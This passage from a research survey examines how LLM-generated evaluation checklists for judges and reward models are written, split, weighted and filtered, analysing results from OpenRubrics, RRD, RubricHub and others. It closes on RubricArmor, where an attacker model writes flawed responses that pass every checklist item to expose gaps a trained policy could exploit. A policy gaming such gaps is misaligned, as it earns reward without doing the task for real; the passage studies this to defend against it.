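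Gunjal and colleagues consider the last two results comparable. This is encouraging for generated lists, since the human lists came from the same benchmark as the test.

In a separate experiment, judges had to tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered version of it. Lists written with reference answers helped them more than lists written without. But if the reference was the approved answer itself, part of that advantage was built in, because a list drawn from an answer tends to favor that answer.

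A single reference also shows only one way to succeed. This matters little when the question has a settled answer, as many medical questions do. A reference for the landlord email would be wrong if it mentioned a baby as well as the daughter, but it could mention the cold weather or leave it out. The generator would have to identify which of the reference's details were optional.

### A chosen and a rejected answer

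A labeled pair of responses gives the generator more information, because it can look for features that one response has and the other lacks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset of lists this way in *OpenRubrics*. Their generator receives the instruction and two responses, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. It writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which restate explicit requests, and principles, which describe qualities that the instruction leaves unstated, such as sound reasoning.

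The pairs came from several sources, and the "chosen" response wasn't always chosen by a person. For one existing dataset of graded responses, the researchers took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For another, the chosen response had passed every automatic check on its constraints. For scientific and medical prompts, they had small open-weight models write responses and used two reward models to pick the best and the worst.

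**The filter.** Liu and colleagues then tested each list on the pair it came from. The model that had written the list read it again with the two responses and predicted which one was better. If the prediction disagreed with the label, they discarded the list. The general rule, for an instruction with several ranked responses, is that the list must lead to the right prediction in at least half of the possible pairs:

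$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{pairs predicted correctly}}{\text{all pairs}} \geq 0.5$$

Even then, the researchers kept only the pairs that the model had predicted correctly. One chosen and one rejected response make a single pair, so accuracy is either 0 or 1 and the threshold requires a correct prediction.

Keeping a list whenever a judge using it picks the better of two responses is a weak test of the list. A judge that ignored the list and guessed would let half of all lists through. If one response were obviously better, the judge would pick it with almost any list, and the list would pass without contributing anything. The filter also keeps or rejects whole lists, so an invented item can survive alongside seven good ones. It does remove lists that lead the judge to the wrong response. A stricter filter would compare the judge's accuracy with and without the list.

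**The trained generator.** Labeled pairs are available for training data but usually not for a new instruction. Liu and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning a model, Qwen3-8B, on the lists that passed the filter. The model's input was the instruction alone. For an instruction $x$ and a list $C$ made up of tokens $C_1, C_2, \dots$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(C_t \mid x, C_{<t})$$

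which means that the model learns to reproduce, from the instruction, a list that another model wrote with both responses in view. He and colleagues' generator for AdvancedIF learned from lists by experts, while this one learned entirely from lists by a model.

The trained generator wrote one of its lists for a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. The list has three hard rules and five principles, one of which is to stay cohesive and focused. The rejected response to this request went off topic with an unrelated multiple-choice question. The generator had not seen that response but wrote a criterion that catches the problem, presumably because responses in its training pairs had often failed in the same way.

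The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7 percent across a set of preference benchmarks when it both wrote the lists and judged with them. Two trained copies, one for writing and one for judging, averaged 70.1 percent. Liu and colleagues credit the contrastive lists and the filter with the 12.4-point gain, but they also trained the judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better lists. Testing the trained generator with the untrained judge would separate the two effects. The judge also compared the two responses as wholes with the list in view, so the figures don't measure how well counting passed items would work.

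Liu and colleagues warn that their lists may carry over biases from the preference data and from the models involved. When a generator is trained on thousands of pairs, an oddity in one pair should have little effect on the lists it writes, but a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, would appear even in lists for instructions unrelated to that bias.

### Pairs of strong answers

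Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a list for training should concentrate on telling very good responses apart. Their reasoning starts from how training changes a model. In the standard formulation, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the responses with the highest rewards, a fraction $c$ of the original model's output, come to make up this share of the trained model's output:

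$$\frac{e^{1/\beta} - e^{(1-c)/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of responses grows to 63 percent of what the trained model writes. If the reward ranks those responses wrongly, most of the model's output is affected, whereas mistakes among the worst responses hardly matter. The researchers calculated that a reward which ranks only the best tenth correctly can come close to the best possible result once training has moved the model a moderate distance.

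The method begins with direct generation, in which GPT-4.1 writes a first list from the prompt, with items weighted from 1 to 3. The model then reads two responses, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites items to capture the difference. In the repeated version, the current list is used to score a pool of responses and the top two become the next pair, so the list has to distinguish between increasingly good responses as it develops.

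In one medical example, two strong responses about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added an item requiring the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two did. A physician would probably agree with this requirement, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied pool had 16 responses per prompt from a range of strong models. The table shows how often the resulting lists agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 1,000 prompts. It also shows how often a small model trained with the lists beat Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1.

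| Responses used to refine the list | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

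Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the cleanest test because only the quality of the responses differs. Great pairs gave better lists for judging strong responses and better results in training. Good pairs did better for judging weaker responses, but only by 1.2 points on 1,000 prompts. Four pairs beat one on every measure, but they also gave GPT-4.1 more chances to revise the list, so the gain is not due to the extra responses alone. Diversity raised both win rates but did not improve accuracy on the stronger responses.

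Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the lists, supply the preferences and judge the trained models, so that disagreements between models would not be confused with the quality of a list. The results therefore show how well a list captures GPT-4.1's preferences. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, the score was 0.300 with the first list, 0.351 with the four diverse pairs and 0.291 with one good pair.

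A model also sorted the revisions by type. Great pairs led more often to splitting complex criteria and setting clear limits on scope, while good pairs led more often to correcting errors and accepting several approaches. These differences were modest. The most common type of revision, requiring the response to state something explicitly, was split 53 to 47 between the two kinds of pair.

### Whose responses to show

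RLCF uses sample responses from weak models, while *Chasing the Tail* uses responses from strong ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its method, RRD (recursive rubric decomposition), starts with a list written with sample responses in view, then splits, filters and reweights the items. The generator is normally given eight responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

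They tested lists on two benchmarks. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and coding, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each of the 350 pairs they used. PPE has about 10,200 pairs of responses, and for each pair a user of a public chatbot site voted for one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each served as generator and judge.

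| List | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt only | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| With responses in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full RRD method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Showing the generator sample responses improved the judge's results in all four settings, by 9 to 24 points over the prompt-only list. In three of them, this made up for most of the harm the prompt-only list had done, but the judge still did slightly better with no list. The exception was GPT-4o on JudgeBench, whose score rose from 55.6 to 66.8.

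Shen and colleagues then varied the source of the samples, using the full method with GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

| Models that wrote the samples | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o only | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3 |

Accuracy fell by 13 points when the small Llama model replaced Gemini. The third row suggests that most of this drop came from losing Gemini's responses rather than from adding weak ones. Removing Gemini without putting a weak model in its place lowered accuracy by 11 points, and adding Llama's responses lowered it by only two more, or seven pairs out of 350.

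The experiment also tests samples only in combination with RRD's later steps. RRD treats any item that more than two samples pass as too broad and splits it. Weak responses fail more items, so RRD splits fewer of them, which Shen and colleagues give as the likely reason for the lower score. A method that leaves the first list unchanged might have a smaller drop in score when the responses are weak.

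RLCF's use of weak models need not conflict with these results, because its lists were used to catch the mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter policy. One of the four candidate models was the same size and from the same family. In JudgeBench, the lists were used to tell apart two responses by GPT-4o, and a sample with elementary mistakes is little help with that. The accuracy figures in *Chasing the Tail* fit this explanation, since great pairs helped most with the stronger responses.

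It seems sensible to choose samples that are about as good as the responses the list will score. For training, some should be better than the policy can write at the start, so that the list can still separate the policy's responses after it improves. No study here tests this rule directly. A test would need to compare weak, strong and mixed samples using a single method and policies of more than one size.

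### Whether strong samples give away the answer

A simpler possible explanation is that Gemini's responses supplied correct answers. JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finds many that GPT-4o misses. If a correct answer from a sample response becomes a checklist item, the judge can look for that answer instead of solving the problem. Accuracy then rises because the judge has a stronger model's answer, even if the other criteria are no better than before.

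RRD's prompt is meant to prevent this by forbidding items that answer the question directly or repeat any of the samples. But it also requires each item to contain everything the judge needs. It gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good item and the version without "Ottawa" as a bad one. A generator can't follow both rules when the user has asked for the capital of Canada.

Some of the published lists contain answers. One user asked how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. The first item on the list requires the response to say that 10 remain. For a multiple-choice question about evidence law, one item requires the response to identify the exception for cases where a person's character is directly at issue. This is nearly the wording of one of the options, though no item names the correct letter.

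Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 405B was given samples from the same two models, yet it scored 56.0 percent on JudgeBench with response-informed lists, slightly below its score without a list. Having the right answer among eight samples is evidently not enough. The generator also has to identify it, and may do so less often when the samples disagree.

An answer can belong in the list. Methods that use a reference answer put it there on purpose, and it is probably the most useful item when training on questions with known answers. But if most of the samples share a wrong answer and it ends up in the list, the policy would learn it. A reference answer that someone has checked is safer than one that a model has inferred from samples.

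Leakage is a problem for comparing methods, however, because a gain may come from access to a stronger model rather than from a better way of writing lists. One control would be to give the judge Gemini's responses without a list. Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar control by having their judge grade directly against the reference answer. Grading with the list still worked better, which suggests that in their case the list contributed something beyond the answer.

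### How ties affect the figures

With checklists written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored 42.9 percent on JudgeBench, which looks worse than guessing. Ties may explain much of this. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, the judge prefers a response only if its score is higher, so equal scores produce no preference. If ties count as errors, the judge can score below 50 percent without ever favoring the wrong response.

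If the prompt-only lists tied on 30 percent of pairs, the 42.9 percent they ranked correctly would be 61 percent of the remaining pairs, which is better than guessing. Ties are likely on this benchmark because two responses by the same model to the same question will often both pass a general item such as "Does the response consider the relevant legal elements?" A list of about 20 specific items with unequal weights will rarely produce a tie. Some of the difference between prompt-only lists and the full method could therefore come from the full method producing fewer ties.

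*Chasing the Tail* states that it counts ties as incorrect. This accounts for the low figures on stronger responses, where the first list scored 40.3 percent. The method is designed to add items that separate responses with equal or nearly equal scores, so some of the rise to 49.2 percent must come from fewer ties. Without the number of ties, we can't tell whether the lists also became more accurate on pairs that weren't tied.

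Zhou and Tan report wins, losses and ties separately, so readers can choose how to count ties. Direct lists score higher than candidate-based ones under all three rules: 75 to 70 if ties count as errors, 82.5 to 77 if each tie earns half a point, and 88 to 81 percent if ties are left out.

Which rule is fair depends on the use. Training relies on differences in score, so a list that often gives responses the same score is a poor one, even if it never scores the worse response higher. Ties call for adding items to the list, whereas scoring the worse response higher means some items should be removed.

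### Items that copy accidents of the samples

Any feature of a sample can become an item, whether or not it matters. Shen and colleagues warn that criteria can become so specific that they track incidental features of the samples, such as quirks of style, instead of lasting preferences. One of their own lists seems to have this problem. A user wanted a sales email for a service that speeds up websites, as short as possible and focused on the money customers would gain. The first list had seven items, including a 100-word limit that the user never set and a ban on technical details.

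RRD split and filtered the items, which left 30. They included a metaphor, industry statistics, a free assessment, placeholders for the recipient's name, and the names of technologies such as caching. Many of these look like features of particular emails. A very short email could not include them all, and the item about technologies contradicts the earlier ban on technical details. A policy trained on this list would learn to write long emails for users who asked for short ones.

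The risk remains even when the responses are labeled as chosen and rejected. Suppose the chosen landlord email differs from the rejected one in five ways: it names Friday, thanks the landlord, has a subject line, uses shorter sentences and gives a phone number. The label shows that the first email is better overall, but not which differences made it better. The generator has to infer that from its general knowledge of such emails, as it would without a label. OpenRubrics' filter can't correct a wrong choice either, because an item about the phone number predicts this pair's label correctly, even if the number was invented and the item therefore rewards a fault.

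More samples help if they come from different sources. If two good emails offer times for a visit and two equally good ones don't, that is evidence the offer is optional. Eight samples from one model may all share a habit, which makes it look like a requirement. This could be another reason GPT-4o did better with Gemini's responses than with only its own.

The best way to check each item that came from a sample is still to compare it with the instruction. The generator or a second model can test whether a response could fail the item and still give the user everything they asked for.

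## Splitting, filtering and weighting the items

A draft list usually needs more work, whether or not the generator had access to any responses. Some items are so broad that every response passes them, some repeat each other, and some require things the user never wanted. Researchers can split the broad items, filter out the faulty ones and give the rest different weights. RRD, the method by Shen and colleagues from the previous section, does all three without human labels.

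### How RRD works

RRD starts with a list that the generator wrote after being given eight sample responses. The judge checks all eight responses against every item. If more than two responses pass an item, the generator splits it into two narrower items. The prompt for this step contains the instruction, the sample responses, the item to split and the other items on the list, which the new items must not overlap.

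New items then go through two filters. The first compares a response by Llama 3 8B with one by GPT-4o and drops any item that favors the Llama response, on the assumption that the stronger model usually writes the better answer. The second uses a model to reject any new item that contradicts or substantially overlaps with an existing item. Two items overlap if one covers at least 70 percent of the other's meaning or is a narrower version of it. An item that the generator splits must therefore be removed from the list, because the filter would otherwise reject all the resulting items.

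The program repeats these steps until it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, lists grew from an average of 7.4 items to about 20 by the third round. Their lengths also varied more, because the process ran out of new items sooner on simple tasks.

Suppose all eight sample emails to the landlord mention the daughter's asthma. RRD would replace R5, which the user did ask for, with narrower items, perhaps "Does the email explain that cold air can make asthma worse?" and "Does it say how often she has attacks?" The user asked for neither of these, and an email can pass the second only if it includes an invented fact.

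### Judging results and the stopping rule

Shen and colleagues scored the finished lists with equal weights, with weights that the generator assigned, and with "whitened" weights that correct for correlation between items.

| List | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before splitting and filtering | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
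| RRD, generator's weights | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Splitting and filtering raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.5 points, assuming the starting lists also had equal weights. Whitened weights added another 2.5 to 3.7 points. Each JudgeBench figure comes from 350 pairs and so has a standard error of about 2.5 points, but the three weightings rank in the same order on PPE's 10,200 pairs. Shen and colleagues did not run RRD without its filters, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from splitting alone.

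They did vary the number of rejected proposals that ends the process, using GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

| Weights | 5 rejections | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68.6 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Generator's | 69.7 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Whitened | 71.4 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 73.1 |

A limit of 15 gave the best accuracy in every row, and the main results use it. Because this test also used JudgeBench, the main JudgeBench figures are probably slightly too high. With equal weights, accuracy rises and falls without a clear trend, and most of that variation could be chance. Accuracy varies less with whitened weights, and their lead over equal weights is largest, at 6.8 points, when splitting continues longest. This is expected if late splits mostly add items that overlap with earlier ones.

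### Why more items should help

Shen and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the chance that a list picks the wrong response from a pair. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the first response is really better and $-1$ if the second is. Item $k$ gives a verdict $\hat{Y}_k$, which is $+1$ if only the first response passes, $-1$ if only the second does, and 0 if they do equally well. The list's verdict $\hat{Y}$ is the sign of the weighted sum of these. The bound uses three quantities:

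- $w$ is the vector of item weights.
- $\mu$ is the vector of edges. The edge $\mu_k$ is the average verdict of item $k$ when the first response is better, so an item that guesses at random has an edge of 0.
- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise $Z_k = \hat{Y}_k - \mu_k Y$. It records how much each item's verdict varies around its average and how far the items go wrong together.

If the first response is better, the weighted sum equals $w^\top\mu$ plus the weighted noise $w^\top Z$. The list errs only if the noise is negative and at least as large as $w^\top\mu$. Assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large deviations are as rare as under a normal distribution. Then

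$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

If the noise depends on which response is better, the bound uses the less favorable of the two covariance matrices. The bound is smallest when $(w^\top\mu)^2 / (w^\top\Sigma w)$, the squared total edge divided by the variance of the total noise, is largest.

The simplest case has $m$ items with equal weights of 1, the same edge $\mu$, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every two. The total edge is $m\mu$. The variance of the total noise is the sum of $m$ variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs:

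$$w^\top\Sigma w = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Dividing $m^2\mu^2$ by this gives

$$\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}$$

With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the values are as follows.

| Items | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.38 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 |
| Limit as items are added | None | 10 | 2 |

If the items are independent, growing a list from seven items to 20 nearly triples the fraction. If their correlation is 0.5, the fraction rises only from 1.75 to 1.90, and adding more items can't raise it above 2. With five independent items, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 8 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, that upper bound never falls below 37 percent, however long the list.

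Setting $\mu = \sigma = 1$ keeps the arithmetic simple, but no real item could have both values, because an item with an edge of 1 would always favor the better response and so have zero variance. A more realistic item might favor the better response in 30 percent of pairs, the worse one in 10 percent and neither in the rest, which gives it an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. Twenty such items would have an error rate of at most 33 percent if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.5 the bound rises to 90 percent, which is uninformative because random guessing has an error rate of only 50 percent. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what improves a list than for estimating how often the list will be wrong.

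The argument also holds only if every item has a positive edge, and invented items often have none. Adding one item with zero edge and the usual noise to five independent items lowers the fraction from 5 to 4.17. With equal weights, a sixth item helps only if its edge is at least about half that of each of the others.

Splitting may break the other conditions too. Two items split from the same parent probably have more correlated errors than two items about different subjects, and narrower items may have smaller edges. Verdicts on items about different subjects can also be correlated, because a strong response tends to pass all of them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a single quality score to each response and finds that this score explains 73 to 85 percent of the dependence between pairs of item verdicts. Knowing which of two responses is better removes only part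 of this dependence, since some responses are much closer in quality than others. When two responses are close, every item becomes less reliable, and adding more items does little to correct this.

### Choosing the weights

If the edges were known, the best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Estimating edges takes labeled pairs, which RRD does without. It estimates only the correlations, from unlabeled scores, and sets

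$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This amounts to converting the item scores into uncorrelated scores with equal variance and counting those equally. Shen and colleagues prove that the choice is the safest one when nothing suggests that any item has more edge than another. On the landlord's list something does, because the Friday deadline plainly matters more than a subject line.

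For example, a list might have three items, two about politeness and courtesy with a correlation of 0.8 and one about the asthma that is independent of both. Under equal weights, the two tone items make up 67 percent of the score. Whitening reduces this to 60 percent, and the best weights for items with equal edges reduce it to 53 percent. Whitening raises the fraction in the bound from 1.96 to 2.07, against a maximum of 2.11. It therefore leaves much of the double counting in place, though in this example the double counting did little harm even under equal weights.

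$\Sigma$ is also hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 20 items based on only eight responses has no inverse, so the method needs more responses or a correction that makes the matrix invertible. Correlations in unlabeled scores also include agreement between items that are both right, so whitening can penalize two good items for agreeing.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RRD's weights separately by keeping the items and the judge's answers fixed and changing only how the answers were combined. Whitening lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 points with another, compared with importance scores from 1 to 5 that the generator had assigned. Shen and colleagues had found gains of 0.9 to 1.3 points over the generator's weights, so whitening has at best a small advantage over a simple importance score.

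The larger gain over equal weights may come partly from ties, which uneven weights mostly avoid. If ties counted as errors and 6 percent of pairs tied under equal weights, breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy by three percentage points. Testing random weights would show how much of the gain depends on correlation.

With labeled pairs, a program can learn the weights. Sun and colleagues did this with about 36,600 pairs and a shared bank of items, from which a small network selects six for each prompt. Training widens the weighted gap between the preferred response and the other one, and a pruning step removes near-duplicates and low-weight items. On RubricBench the method reached 82.8 percent, compared with 83.1 percent for the same judge using human-written lists. But items from a shared bank are less specific to a request than the items in this survey usually are, and the judge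 also stated which response it preferred on each item. The result shows the value of labels more than the value of weighting a list written for one instruction.

### How splitting changes a score

Splitting an item that joins two requirements with "and" allows partial credit, so scores rise. An item with "or" gives full credit if either part is true, so splitting it lowers scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) uses these opposite predictions to test whether bundled items affect medical grading. The researchers replace an item worth $P$ points with $N$ items worth $P/N$ each and have the same grader mark the same responses again. If the grader had merely become more lenient, both kinds of score would rise.

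Not every item should be split, and those that offer alternatives with "or" are an example. If "Does the email end with the user's name or 'Your tenant'?" were split into two items, every normal email would lose half the points for its sign-off, because it would use only one of the two.

Dividing the points also keeps the requirement's total weight the same. RRD with equal weights doesn't do this, so splitting an item in two doubles its influence and shrinks that of everything else. In the sales email from the previous section, where the user wanted the text "as short as possible", brevity was one of seven items before splitting and one of 30 afterward, so its share of the score fell from 14 to 3 percent. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the general problem that several minor items can together outweigh an essential one under equal weights.

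### When splitting goes too far

Several of the lists that Shen and colleagues published have lost basic requirements. One user wrote only "Write me an essay about monkeys." The first list had seven items, which asked for an essay in continuous prose that stayed on the subject and did not confuse monkeys with apes. The final list has 33 items, covering seed dispersal, trickster figures in folklore, the ethics of research and monkeys in dance. None of them requires prose or rules out apes, so a bulleted list about chimpanzees would not be marked down for its format or for describing the wrong animal.

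Splitting even reversed a requirement in the list for a question about Greek influence on science. An early item required the judge to reject answers that credited the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review, but a later one requires the response to identify how Greek dialectic shaped peer review. For the question about how many apples are left, RRD added two items that call for imaginative storytelling.

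The splitting rule encourages such items. An item avoids being split only if at least six of the eight samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fail it. Under the definition in the first section, every acceptable response passes every item. So if most of the samples are acceptable, an item that six of them fail describes an optional merit, not a requirement. Merits can help to rank two good responses, but a response can lack most of them and still be exactly what the user wanted.

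Shen and colleagues recognize the danger of over-splitting and rely on the overlap filter and the limit on rejections to contain it. Neither safeguard checks whether the user would care about an item.

An independent test by Sun and colleagues suggests that RRD's effect depends on the task. Their reproduction of RRD scored 57.6 percent on RubricBench, slightly below the 59.0 percent for lists that the same judge wrote from the prompt alone. Compared with those lists, RRD scored 10.6 points higher on chat and 4.0 higher on safety, but 5.2 to 7.6 points lower on instruction following, science and code. In those three areas a single failed requirement often decides which response is better, and a long list gives that requirement less weight. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have missed details in reproducing RRD, but the pattern is plausible. RRD's gains on JudgeBench,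 which also has questions with right answers, may owe more to the correct answers in Gemini's samples.

Narrow items are also more likely to reject acceptable work. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *WebDevJudge* that model-written test plans for websites were often either too generic to separate two sites or so specific that they failed a site for a harmless variation. One requirement was a row of stars for rating "Demonstration". The model judges rejected a site that labelled the same row "Presentation", although a person accepted it.

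Splitting can also hide what is missing from a response as a whole. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that, on tasks where completeness matters, a judge does better when it reads a detailed list and gives one overall verdict than when it answers each item separately.

Qian and colleagues found a partial remedy. They grouped human-written items under broader headings and edited correct responses to fail particular items. The judge had to identify exactly which items each response failed. Showing the judge the headings above an item improved accuracy in all six of their settings, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Using the headings to skip groups that looked fine lowered accuracy in all six, by up to 7.5 points, because wrongly skipping a group meant missing every failure in it.

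They also tested whether building a list as a tree, through headings, covers more of what human experts ask for. With one model doing the matching, a single plain list covered 52.2 percent and a tree covered 57.4 percent. But many plain lists averaged 56.8 percent, so most of the apparent gain was probably because the single plain list happened to score low. With a second model doing the matching, the tree beat the average by 2.8 points. A fairer comparison would pool the items from the plain lists, since a tree also uses many model calls to build one list.

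### Removing duplicates

Methods differ in how similar two items must be before one is removed. Zhou and Tan's library first compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then has a model merge the items in each group of similar ones. Comparing embeddings takes little compute, but it can group "under 150 words" with "over 150 words", so the model needs to check that items match in meaning before merging them.

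RRD's threshold of 70 percent looks fairly strict, but overlapping items still get through. The monkey list has one item on how monkeys keep ecosystems balanced and diverse by interacting with other animals and plants, and another on how the same interactions support biodiversity. The list for the sales email has two items about search rankings.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, took the opposite approach and built lists for about 110,000 instructions in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a list given a reference response. A model then merges the lists. Finally, it reads two high-scoring responses and adds harder items that separate exceptional responses from excellent ones. The merging prompt tells the model to combine two items only if they mean exactly the same thing, and to keep the higher of their weights. Under this rule,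 "the code compiles" and "the code compiles without warnings" stay as separate items.

RRD's rule would remove one of those items. Keeping both protects coverage, but code that doesn't compile then fails both. Cautious merging suits an all-or-nothing score, but duplicates distort a pass rate, so a pass rate needs stricter merging or shared weights.

Unlike RRD, RubricHub keeps the original items when it adds harder ones, so a basic requirement stays on the list even if good responses meet it. The lists get long, averaging more than 30 items for writing and medicine. To test each stage, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on medical prompts with the lists from that stage.

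| Lists used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With design rules and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder items added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Scores rise at every stage, but merging adds only 1.2 and 1.5 points. The largest gain, from 75.6 to 79.5 on LLMEval-Med (a clinical benchmark that physicians checked), is doubtful. Li and colleagues report 75.3 in another comparison for what appears to be the same final setup, and at that score the harder items would bring no gain on this benchmark.

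### Filtering by how responses score

RRD's check against a weaker model can delete a requirement the user stated. If GPT-4o writes a landlord email of 170 words and Llama 3 8B writes one of 140, only the Llama email meets the word limit, so the filter drops R2. Shen and colleagues concede that the weaker model may be right about brevity, caution, expressing uncertainty or refusing requests. They recommend turning the filter off where these qualities matter, or checking against several strong models.

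Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, filtered their items only after grading. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 items, and three judges applied them to responses from 16 models. The researchers then removed items of four kinds:

- trivial items, which all 16 models passed
- impossible items, which all 16 failed
- misaligned items, which the two best models failed and the worst one passed
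- unstable items, on which GPT-4.1 changed its answer across three identical runs

An item was placed in one of the first three groups only if at least two judges agreed. The filters removed 4,512 items, or 34.9 percent, and left 19 conversations with no items.

Any two judges gave at least 14 of the 16 models the same rank before filtering, and all 16 afterward. The average gap between neighboring models widened by 47 percent, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues present as an improvement in telling models apart. Most or all of the increase comes from dividing by fewer items. An item that every model passes adds nothing to the difference between two models' pass counts, but it increases the total that difference is divided by. If all the removed items were of that kind, cutting the list from 12,920 items to 8,408 would widen every gap by 54 percent. The share of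 verdicts on which all three judges agreed fell from 87.6 to 83.8 percent because the easy items were gone.

The filter for misaligned items has the same weakness as RRD's, though it takes two strong models and a majority of judges to trigger the filter. It also makes the results partly circular, since the researchers used the models' ranking to choose the items and then used those items to rank the same models. They have not yet compared the ranking with human judgments.

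The check for unstable items carries less risk, because it tests whether a judge can apply an item consistently, not which model the item favors. Zhou and Tan's library has a related step that tests whether a model can enforce each item. But a consistent judge can still be consistently wrong, and invented items, such as whether an email thanks the landlord, are often very easy to apply.

Qian and colleagues had two judges use candidate revisions of checklist items to score six responses of varying quality, then chose the revisions that best separated the responses and on which the judges agreed. Of these, 17.8 percent failed a check of whether they made sense for the task. Running that check before choosing by the other two criteria gave an average accuracy of 49.9 percent on 750 RubricBench pairs, compared with 49.0 percent for those two criteria alone and 48.1 percent for the unrevised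 items. The differences are small, but this order requires no extra work and keeps out items that separate responses for the wrong reason.

The full method, which applies this order at every split, beat lists written with the responses in view by 0.6 to 8.3 points on all six benchmarks in the main comparison. On JudgeBench, it judged 64.3 percent of the 350 pairs correctly, only four more pairs than the same judge with no list.

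A filter for trivial items can also remove an essential one, such as R7 if all 16 models avoid threatening the landlord. Keeping R7 adds only one question for the judge, and a model outside those 16 might make the threat.

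## Finding missing items by looking for bad responses that pass

Filters can only remove items, so they can't add a requirement that the checklist is missing. One way to find a missing item is to look for a bad response that passes every item on the list. By the definition in the first section, a response that passes every item should be acceptable, so the fault in such a response points to the missing item.

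RubricArmor, the method by Yang and colleagues, has a language model write bad responses that pass the checklist, to expose gaps before a policy can exploit them in training.

### One round on the landlord email

RubricArmor starts from a directly generated list. Suppose the list is items G1 to G9 from the section on direct generation, none of which is about invented facts.

A model called the attacker reads the instruction, the current list and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete response that should pass every item but fail the task, and it describes the fault. For example, it might write a courteous email of 110 words that asks for the repair by Friday, mentions the daughter's asthma, thanks the landlord and says she spent last week in hospital. The user never mentioned a hospital, so they would be telling the landlord something false. If the attacker can't produce a response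 with a serious fault, it may submit nothing.

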